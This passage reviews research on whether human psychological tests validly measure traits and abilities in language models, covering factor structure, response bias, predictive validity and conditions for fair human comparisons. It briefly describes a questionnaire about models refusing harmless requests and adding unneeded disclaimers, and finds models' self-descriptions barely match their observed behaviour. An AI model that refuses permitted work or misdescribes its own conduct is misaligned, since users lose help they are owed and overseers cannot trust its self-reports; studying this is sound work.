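Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. People's answers fall into five groups of related items, one for each trait, but the models' answers didn't do so in any version of the experiment.

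One questionnaire item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. *Position* reports that its loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, but only 0.25 when GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times. Squaring these loadings shows that openness accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared 365 people with three OpenAI models, each of which answered two questionnaires roughly 400 times. One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On a questionnaire about "dark" traits such as sadism, the other two models' answers had too little in common to justify looking for any factors. On the more general questionnaire, the analysis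 with the expected six factors produced impossible correlations greater than 1 for GPT-3.5 and never reached a solution for the other version of GPT-4.

The expected factors didn't fit people well either. Peereboom and colleagues' human sample scored only 0.75 on a commonly used index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. In the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, a statistical model with one factor for each trait scored 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4, so poor fit alone barely distinguished them. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts, such as sociability and assertiveness for extraversion, gave better evidence of a difference, because the index rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

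Neither team could formally test whether the loadings and intercepts were equal, because that test requires the expected factors to fit each group first.

### What counts as a population of models

Factor analysis depends on differences between test-takers, and it isn't obvious who the test-takers are when the subject is a language model. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and its repeated answers as the members. But if a psychologist gave one woman the same questionnaire 400 times, the results would show how her answers vary from one occasion to the next. That variation might have little to do with the traits on which people differ. The same objection applies to the low loading for GPT-4's inventiveness.

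Sühr and colleagues (2023) created variation by having the models answer as 100 invented characters, including a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga every day. Because the variation is between characters, the analysis shows how a model portrays different people. A model could portray them badly and still have stable habits of its own.

Researchers can also treat each model as one test-taker. *Position* mentions a public ranking of about 4,500 models, but developers built many of them from a few original models, so they are much less independent than 4,500 people would be.

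Models may also differ from one another, so a test could work the same way in people and one model but not in people and another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared models that were imitating people based on the same demographic information. In several comparisons between two models, 17 to 22 of the 44 items on a personality questionnaire had significantly different loadings.

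### Agreeing with opposite statements

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models, each treated as one test-taker, with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The questionnaire measures neuroticism with both forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". A test-taker who answers according to the content will tend to agree with one kind and disagree with the other.

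For each trait, the researchers correlated the average answers to statements describing the trait with the average answers to statements describing its opposite. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other.

Meyer and colleagues separated each test-taker's trait from its response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says. If F is the average answer to forward-keyed items, R the average answer to reverse-keyed items and m the midpoint of the scale, then

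trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones has a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3, the neutral midpoint, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only forward-keyed items, both would have scored 4.

By this method, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. Models could have traits and still produce these figures. If companies had trained all their models to be equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in agreeableness, and bias would account for most of the remaining differences. But the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint, and equally agreeable models would have scored well above it on agreeableness.

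A scoring mistake can also make people and models look more different than they are. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier analysis in which the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items were already reversed but the models' answers weren't. The mistake roughly doubled the apparent gap on those items.

Meyer and colleagues' study provides some evidence against a mistake of this kind. Five of their models gave the same answer to every item. Such models raise the correlation if answers are left unreversed, because their averages on both kinds of item are equal, and lower it if answers are reversed. When the researchers left these five out, the correlations fell to between +0.55 and +0.74, as expected if the scoring was right.

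The other 24 instruments in the study measured attitudes to risk, some of them through choices between lotteries. When nearly all the items on an instrument were keyed in the same direction, models' answers were so consistent that psychologists would normally take them as evidence of a coherent trait. On instruments that balanced forward- and reverse-keyed items, this consistency disappeared, while people's answers remained fairly consistent.

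The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude tested in April and May 2026, were less biased than the models that anyone can download, but still more biased than the average person.

Tests of theory of mind can have the same weakness as a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. For example, LLaMA2 probably outscored people on the original faux pas test because it tended to assume ignorance.

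### Whether scores predict behaviour

Another way to check a test is to see whether its scores predict what a test-taker does elsewhere. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* did this with 17 models. The researchers compared scores on a sexism questionnaire with the language the models used in reference letters for men and women. They also compared racism scores with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white people who were moving house, and morality scores with the models' advice on everyday dilemmas.

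The models' questionnaire scores were related to each other as the researchers expected from studies of people, but they didn't match the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism, some correlations between the scores and behaviour were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in the task. A company that chose the model with the best questionnaire score could get one of the worst for writing references.

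The study didn't test measurement invariance. The researchers left out factor analysis because they didn't know how to construct a suitable sample of models. They also didn't measure how well the questionnaires predict the same behaviour in people, so the study shows that the scores predict these models' behaviour poorly, but not how much better they would predict people's.

### Whether the construct is missing or the test is wrong

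When a questionnaire's factor structure in people does not appear in models, the models may lack the trait, or they may have it but the questionnaire fails to measure it. Sühr and colleagues (2023) point out that the scores are unusable either way. That is right for anyone who only wants to compare scores, but finding out whether models have the trait requires knowing which explanation is correct.

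*Position* compares giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm. A reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died, because it never had a pulse. Other cases are less clear. Meyer and colleagues note that many questionnaire items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a will. A model might have a stable tendency to be outgoing in conversation that this item couldn't detect.

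Factor analysis can also fail because the test-takers are too similar. If a hundred adults all got every question right on a simple false-belief test, there would be no correlations to analyse, but nobody would conclude that they lacked theory of mind. Peereboom and colleagues had this problem with the version of GPT-4 that always gave the same answers.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether using questions designed for people was the problem by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors, which appeared again when Contreras split the data in half.

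He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The people's ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so they weren't just noise. Human vocabulary therefore can't fully explain why models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour so badly, and a test can have a stable factor structure without measuring what its name suggests.

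Models' answers may also vary in ways that human questionnaires weren't built to measure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a common component in models' answers that was positively related to items about inner life and negatively to socially desirable ones. The researchers interpret this component partly as a tendency to attribute experiences to oneself. If so, two models could get different anxiety scores because one is more likely to say that it feels anything at all.

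### How much invariance a comparison needs

Strict invariance is so demanding that human tests often fail it. Peereboom and colleagues note that factor structures regularly differ between groups of people, for example because of culture. Contreras also considers poor fit typical of broad personality factors. If researchers compare countries using questionnaires that don't work exactly the same way everywhere, it may seem unfair to require exact equivalence before comparing people with models.

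Some failures matter more than others. Suppose a 20-item test meets the scalar requirement except for one item, on which the models' intercept is 0.3 higher. That item raises the models' average by only 0.015, but the test would still fail the requirement in a large enough sample. If the intercepts were 0.3 higher on all 20 items, the models' average would be 0.3 too high. Unequal error matters even less when comparing averages, because error averages out to zero, so the comparison doesn't require strict invariance.

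A weaker claim may also need less invariance. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios about cultural values and varied the topic and the role the model had to play. Some of the models also answered in Russian. The scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. A researcher could use such a test to judge which of two models is more traditional, but not how traditional either one is.

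These points weaken the case for requiring strict invariance, but they don't justify the personality comparisons. People in different cultures may interpret a few items differently, whereas in Meyer and colleagues' study, the correlations between forward- and reverse-keyed items had opposite signs in people and models for every trait, which is far too large a difference to ignore.

### Evidence on abilities

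In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the results of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They wanted to know whether benchmarks that seem to need the same human ability rank models in the same order. Their main analysis used 52 models with fewer than ten billion parameters, because if the models had varied more in size, the rankings would mostly have reflected size.

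They converted the rank correlation r between two benchmarks into a distance, √(2(1 − r)). The distance is 0 for identical rankings, about 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. They then grouped the benchmarks that were close together.

| Benchmarks | Rank correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and science questions (RACE and OpenBookQA) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) | 0.855 | 0.54 |
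| Common sense (SIQA and PIQA) | 0.058 | 1.37 |

Benchmarks based on school and university exams also formed a group, but three benchmarks for summarising texts fell into three different groups. Zan and colleagues concluded that some abilities that go together in people, such as understanding a text and summarising it, are separate in models.

The study can't establish that contrast, because no people took the benchmarks. The researchers instead based the human groupings on surveys of the field and descriptions of each benchmark. One of the summarising benchmarks is in Chinese and another is in English, so a person who read only English would also do well on one and badly on the other. The groups also changed in models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, so there may be no single structure of abilities that holds for all models.

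Even benchmarks that rank models in the same order may not measure the ability they are named after. *Position* notes that their scores might all reflect a model's size and how much text it was trained on. A model that beats another on two mathematics benchmarks may just have had more training, whereas a child who is good at both algebra and geometry may have a talent for mathematics.

For theory of mind, Sohail and colleagues came closer to testing whether the same process produces the answers in people and models. They fitted the same mathematical models of decision-making to 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models. This resembles a test of configural invariance, because it tests whether the same structure fits both groups. But even in people, the evidence for the best-fitting structure was fairly modest. In the employee game, that structure predicted their choices better than a no-learning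 strategy by 60 points on the researchers' measure, with a standard error of about 26.

Giving altered items to both people and models can also reveal a lack of invariance. Llama-3.1 did better than children on letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet but worse on puzzles in a made-up one. If both sets of puzzles measured one ability in the same way in both groups, the group with more of that ability would do better on both sets. So either the puzzles work differently in children and models, or they require more than one ability. Webb and colleagues offer an explanation of the second kind, that puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets also require counting.

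A direct test for false-belief stories would compare people and models with the same total score. Suppose 200 people and 200 models each solve 14 of 20 stories, but 85% of the people and only 30% of the models solve one in which the object is on a box instead of in it. That story would measure something different in the two groups, unless the other 19 stories did and so made the total scores a poor basis for matching. Such a result is plausible, at least for models of GPT-4's generation, because GPT-4's score fell from nearly perfect to zero when Shapira and colleagues made this change. The hardest part would be finding 200 models different enough from each other to count as separate test-takers.

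### Adults and children

Comparisons between adults and children also depend on invariance. *Position* gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance exam that nobody would use to assess young children, because it is designed for older teenagers. A seven-year-old's low score might reflect weak reading more than weak reasoning.

The stories were long and complicated in the invented test on which adults scored 95%, seven-year-olds 70% and a model 80%. If their length lowered the children's average by 15 points but didn't affect the model's score, the children would have averaged 85% on shorter versions and beaten the model. A researcher who wants to place the model between children and adults therefore has to show that the test works the same way in all three groups, not just in adults and the model.

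## What a valid human comparison would need

Checking that a test works the same way in children, adults and models guards against only one of the mistakes researchers can make in a comparison. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, gives 14 pieces of advice for testing language models, from checking what was in a model's training data to specifying which people it is compared with. *From Prompts to Constructs* takes five sources of evidence about what a score means from the professional standards for psychological tests: the test's content, the processes behind the answers, how answers to different items relate to each other, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores.

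Eight conditions cover most of this advice. Each prevents a particular mistake, and a modest claim needs fewer of them than an ambitious one.

### The claim, the answer key and the people

**The claim needs to define what "having" the capacity means.** Otherwise, people can mistake a disagreement about words for one about results. Researchers should write the definition before the test and state which result would count against the claim. Lin suggests naming what a test measures after the behaviour itself, such as "response organisation" instead of "conscientiousness", and using the human word only when the test has been shown to measure the same thing in people and models.

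The claim must also be able to fail the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* takes this requirement from Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to face "grave danger" of being refuted. In one human sample, the average scores for the Big Five traits fell between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A program that chose its answers at random would average about 3 on every trait, so finding that a model's averages look human barely tests the claim.

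**A valid comparison needs a test validated in the reference group.** Otherwise, researchers may judge a model by an answer key that people would fail. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people items from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning that are widely used on AI systems. On average, people agreed with the key only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The key's answer is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, so a model that answered as most people did would be marked wrong.

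Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since people moved a slider instead of choosing an answer. Researchers still shouldn't assume that people would score 100%. Ivanova recommends giving people the exact items and wording that the model gets. To make a claim about a capacity, researchers also need evidence that people's scores depend on it, such as the evidence Cronbach and Meehl assembled for their anxiety test.

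**A valid comparison needs a reference group and baseline that fit the claim.** Otherwise the conclusion may depend on who took the test or how researchers combined their answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also justify summarising people's results differently from the model's, and explain any lack of a human baseline. Under these rules, a report that listed a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 would have to explain that this figure pools several people's attempts.

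Psychology relies heavily on participants from rich, educated Western countries, and Ivanova points out that such people also wrote a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. A model may therefore resemble them more than it resembles people in general. The best sample for testing a claim about a capacity includes some people who have it and some who lack it, because if everyone passes, researchers can't tell whether the test distinguishes the two groups.

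### The testing conditions and the items

**Matched conditions** keep researchers from mistaking an unfamiliar procedure for a missing capacity, or the effect of extra help for a greater capacity. By default, Ivanova would give people and models the same instructions, and would give neither any practice if people can manage without it. She accepts departures that researchers explain and justify. The experiments on nested sentences and grammar showed that departures are sometimes necessary, because the same procedure can make very different demands on people and models. The best evidence comes from varying the disputed demand and reporting every result.

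*From Prompts to Constructs* describes a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. In 2025, one team took models' failures as a sign of a fundamental barrier to reasoning. A critic replied that some models had run into limits on the length of their answers. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves, so a solver who knows the method could still run out of room. The critic also found that the team had marked models wrong for not solving some puzzles of another kind in the same study that had no solution. Trying those puzzles on people first would probably have revealed the problem.

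A valid comparison would need **new and altered items, with controls**, to prevent a shortcut from passing as a capacity. Ivanova's main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests everyday knowledge with pairs of sentences. In one, the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too small, and the question is what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020, models were getting more than 90% of these items right.

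More than a tenth of the original items could be solved through simple associations, such as the one between "racecar" and "fast". Another team then removed the information that a solver needs, leaving fragments such as "because it's too large". Nobody can tell from this fragment whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, but models still did better than chance. If a model gets 90% on the full sentences and 65% on the fragments, where guessing would give 50%, the 90% overstates how much it relies on everyday knowledge.

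Writing thousands of new items doesn't solve the problem if they are bad. A larger successor to the Winograd test used sentences written by online workers, and some of the sentences relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that someone good at maths is likely to be a professor. Researchers also can't check the training data of most commercial models, so Ivanova recommends open models for basic science, while accepting that people will need to know what the commercial ones can do.

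### What lies behind the score

A valid comparison needs evidence that the test measures the same thing in people and models. Without it, researchers can mistake a difference in how the test works for a difference in capacity. The best evidence is a formal test of measurement invariance. If there are too few models for that, researchers can compare people and models with similar total scores item by item, and check whether changing an item affects both groups in the same way.

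If a claim concerns the process behind the answers, the comparison needs evidence about that process, because a model and a person can reach the same answers by different methods. Patterns of errors help, but Lin also requires experiments that disable or alter parts of the model to support the claim that it works as the human mind does.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system without the human mechanism can't do the task, when a different mechanism may also work. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) examined visual reasoning tasks that earlier work had suggested might require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. It found that feedback might not be necessary.

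A valid comparison would need evidence that test scores predict behaviour outside the test, so that researchers don't treat skill at one test as a general ability. Ivanova argues that it is more plausible that a model can reason if it does well on 20 reasoning tests that differ in content and format than if it does well on one. It would be better still if the scores predicted behaviour that isn't part of any test. For example, a model that understands false beliefs should also notice that a colleague who missed a meeting doesn't know its time has changed, and tell her.

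A test designed for people can fail to predict a model's performance because it doesn't check for faults that people rarely have. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* warns that testing models on the American bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mentions three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. Human lawyers seldom invent cases, so the exam presumably doesn't check for this.

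A low correlation between test scores and outside behaviour may also mean that the scores are unstable. A test's reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how consistent its scores are, and the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of that number. With a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.63. Models' answers can be very unstable. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study in which relabelling the two options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Researchers should therefore repeat and reword a test before deciding that it doesn't predict outside behaviour.

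### Which claims need which conditions

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can sort customer complaints by urgency as well as its staff do. The company needs a sample of recent complaints, a standard for judging the answers and the staff's results. The model can use any method and any software it would have on the job. Whether the model understands the customers' distress matters only if that affects how it sorts complaints unlike those in the sample.

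It takes much more evidence to show that the model has the capacity that lets adults recognise distress, and still more to show that it recognises distress in the same way they do.

| Condition | "Does this job as well as adults" | "Has the capacity adults have" | "Does it the way adults do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear claim | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Test validated in people | Must represent the job | Needed | Needed |
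| Fitting people and baseline | People who do the job | Needed | Needed |
| Matched conditions | Each works as it would on the job | Needed, especially after a fail | Needed |
| New and altered items | New cases like those on the job | Needed, especially after a pass | Needed |
| Same thing measured in both | Not needed | Needed to compare amounts | Needed |
| Evidence about the process | Not needed | Helpful | Needed |
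| Prediction outside the test | Results on the job | Needed | Needed |

Lin's requirements follow a similar pattern. He asks for little more than accuracy and reliability when a researcher uses a model as a tool, and for the most evidence when she treats it as a model of the mind. He is stricter about claims in between, requiring evidence of how test items relate to one another for any psychological description of a model. That seems too strict for showing that a capacity is present, because good controls on many different tasks could show this before there were enough models for a factor analysis. But researchers do need to know that the scale works the same way in models and people before claiming that a model has *more* of the capacity.

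### The conditions applied to the analogy study

Stevenson and colleagues asked whether models can still solve letter analogies when the alphabet is unfamiliar, as adults and eight-year-olds can. They used the Greek alphabet, which is close to the familiar one, and a list of symbols, which is further from it. A University of Amsterdam press release goes further, quoting Stevenson as saying that even young children understand that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, whereas models "lack this abstract insight" and mainly recognise familiar patterns.

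| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear claim | Met for the study's question | Carrying the skill over means still solving the puzzles when the alphabet changes |
| Test validated in people | Partly met | Adults beat children, as they generally do on analogies, but they would also beat them on many other tests |
| Fitting people and baseline | Met | Adults and children both took the puzzles |
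| Matched conditions | Partly met | The puzzles need few words and little knowledge, but finding a symbol's place may be harder for models |
| New and altered items | Met | The new alphabets keep the rules and change the symbols |
| Same thing measured in both | Unmet | Llama-3.1 and the children changed places between alphabets, and there were too few models for a statistical test |
| Evidence about the process | Partly met | The models' drop fits reliance on familiar patterns, but has other possible causes |
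| Prediction outside the test | Unmet | All the puzzles were letter strings |

The study's best feature is its comparison of changes in scores between alphabets. Llama-3.1 scored between the children and the adults in the ordinary alphabet, so that result alone could be used to argue that it performs better or worse than humans. With the symbols, the children averaged 67%, slightly more than their 62% in the ordinary alphabet, and the adults also coped easily, while some models fell below 20%. Because the models lost accuracy when neither group of people did, the conclusion no longer depends on whether they are compared with children or adults.

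This is good evidence that the models tested didn't carry the skill over as people did. The press release's claim about insight needs more evidence. Webb and colleagues explained GPT-4's failures by saying that models have trouble finding a letter's position in a strange alphabet, and that could apply here too. Lewis and Mitchell's check, in which a model names the symbol next to a given one, can help show whether it does. If a model passed the check but still failed the puzzles, that would be much better evidence for the claim about insight. The press release also says that children "easily defeated AI", which wasn't true of Llama-3.1 in the ordinary alphabet.

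### Replacing human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* proposes replacing human tests with new ones built around the ways models differ from each other. Part of its argument is that researchers can run experiments on models that nobody could run on people. They can give one model the same question with the answers in a different order, or train several models on the same material so that all of them start with the same preparation.

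The paper acknowledges that the proposal leaves difficult questions open. A new test must be validated on a population, which is as hard to define here as it was in the personality studies. Models also change so quickly that a representative sample may soon be out of date. Without a theory of what is being measured, a test can favour some abilities without justification. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average favours a model that is good at law, though nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry.

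According to the paper, such tests can still rank models usefully. When researchers rebuilt two sets of test images, programs' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. That stability depends on the programs having learned from the same data. People and language models learn from different data, so a model that beats people on one test may not beat them on a similar one.

New tests written for models would be better for many purposes, such as choosing between two models. They can't fully replace human comparisons, because a question like "Does this model understand beliefs as well as a seven-year-old?" is partly about seven-year-olds. They would also need controls and evidence that their scores predict behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire was written for models, yet its scores barely matched the models' behaviour.

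### Testing for the features of a theory

Another proposal is to keep the human concept of a capacity without using human scores as the standard for it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind is a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, so it should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A system could have such a theory even if its predictions differed from ours.

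Researchers tested a version of GPT-4o in November 2024 with stories about a man called Jason, who can open a box beside him or a basket across the room. The stories covered all 243 combinations of what Jason likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there. GPT-4o's predictions agreed 87% of the time with a program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort. Always answering "the box" would have matched the program 85% of the time, but GPT-4o chose the basket in about a quarter of the stories.

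To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues replaced the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with two genres, action and romance. They report that agreement with the program fell to 60%. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two sets of stories was also only 0.48.

In the consistency test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to infer Jason's beliefs or desires from what he did. They then checked whether GPT-4o would predict the same action when given those beliefs or desires. It did so 56% to 89% of the time, depending on the story and what it had to infer. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has no abstract or consistent theory of mind.

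The consistency test is an advance because it needs no answer key and could reveal a theory of mind unlike ours. The abstractness test is less secure. The researchers treat the two sets of stories as logically equivalent, but someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both, whereas someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action romance. Some of GPT-4o's changed predictions may therefore have been sensible. Human answers can help check a test even when they aren't the standard for the model. Giving people both sets of stories would show whether they change their predictions too, and how consistent they are.

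### Keeping human tests as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes testing for artificial general intelligence with the kinds of test that psychologists give people. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and argues that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on decades of research to divide human intelligence into separate abilities.

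*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly for its tests and its precise choice of reference group. It objects that the definition doesn't say whether doing well when prompted is enough. It also notes that the systems tested in 2025 didn't qualify because they had serious weaknesses, notably in storing long-term memories, despite being strong on knowledge.

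Requiring a match on every ability helps guard against reading too much into one high score. But the list of abilities comes from studies of which skills go together in people, and those skills may group differently in models. The definition is safest when used as a standard for performance. Researchers would still need evidence that the tests measure the same underlying abilities in models before concluding that a model that met the standard had an adult's abilities.

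### Whether any study could meet every condition

The eight conditions help readers judge how strong a study's evidence is and which explanations remain open. A study does not have to meet all of them to count as evidence, so they are useful even if, as a critic might object, no study of models could meet all eight and few studies of people do.

The evidence on children doesn't meet all of these requirements either. For example, nobody has shown that the tests for infants measure the same thing as the tests for four-year-olds. Psychologists are still confident that seven-year-olds understand false beliefs, because many studies with different weaknesses reach the same conclusion. Researchers can't give animals verbal instructions, so they rely on controls instead.

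Counting the conditions a study meets is a poor way to grade it, because some failures invalidate the whole comparison. If a model has memorised the answers, its high score is not good evidence of ability, however well the human sample was chosen.

Evidence about four-year-olds in 1985 still applies to four-year-olds now, but a company can replace a model within months, and *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that evidence of a test's reliability stops applying with each new version. But studies are much easier to repeat with models. A researcher can give a new model thousands of items in a day, each in a fresh chat so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. The results from people can be reused as long as the items and conditions stay the same.
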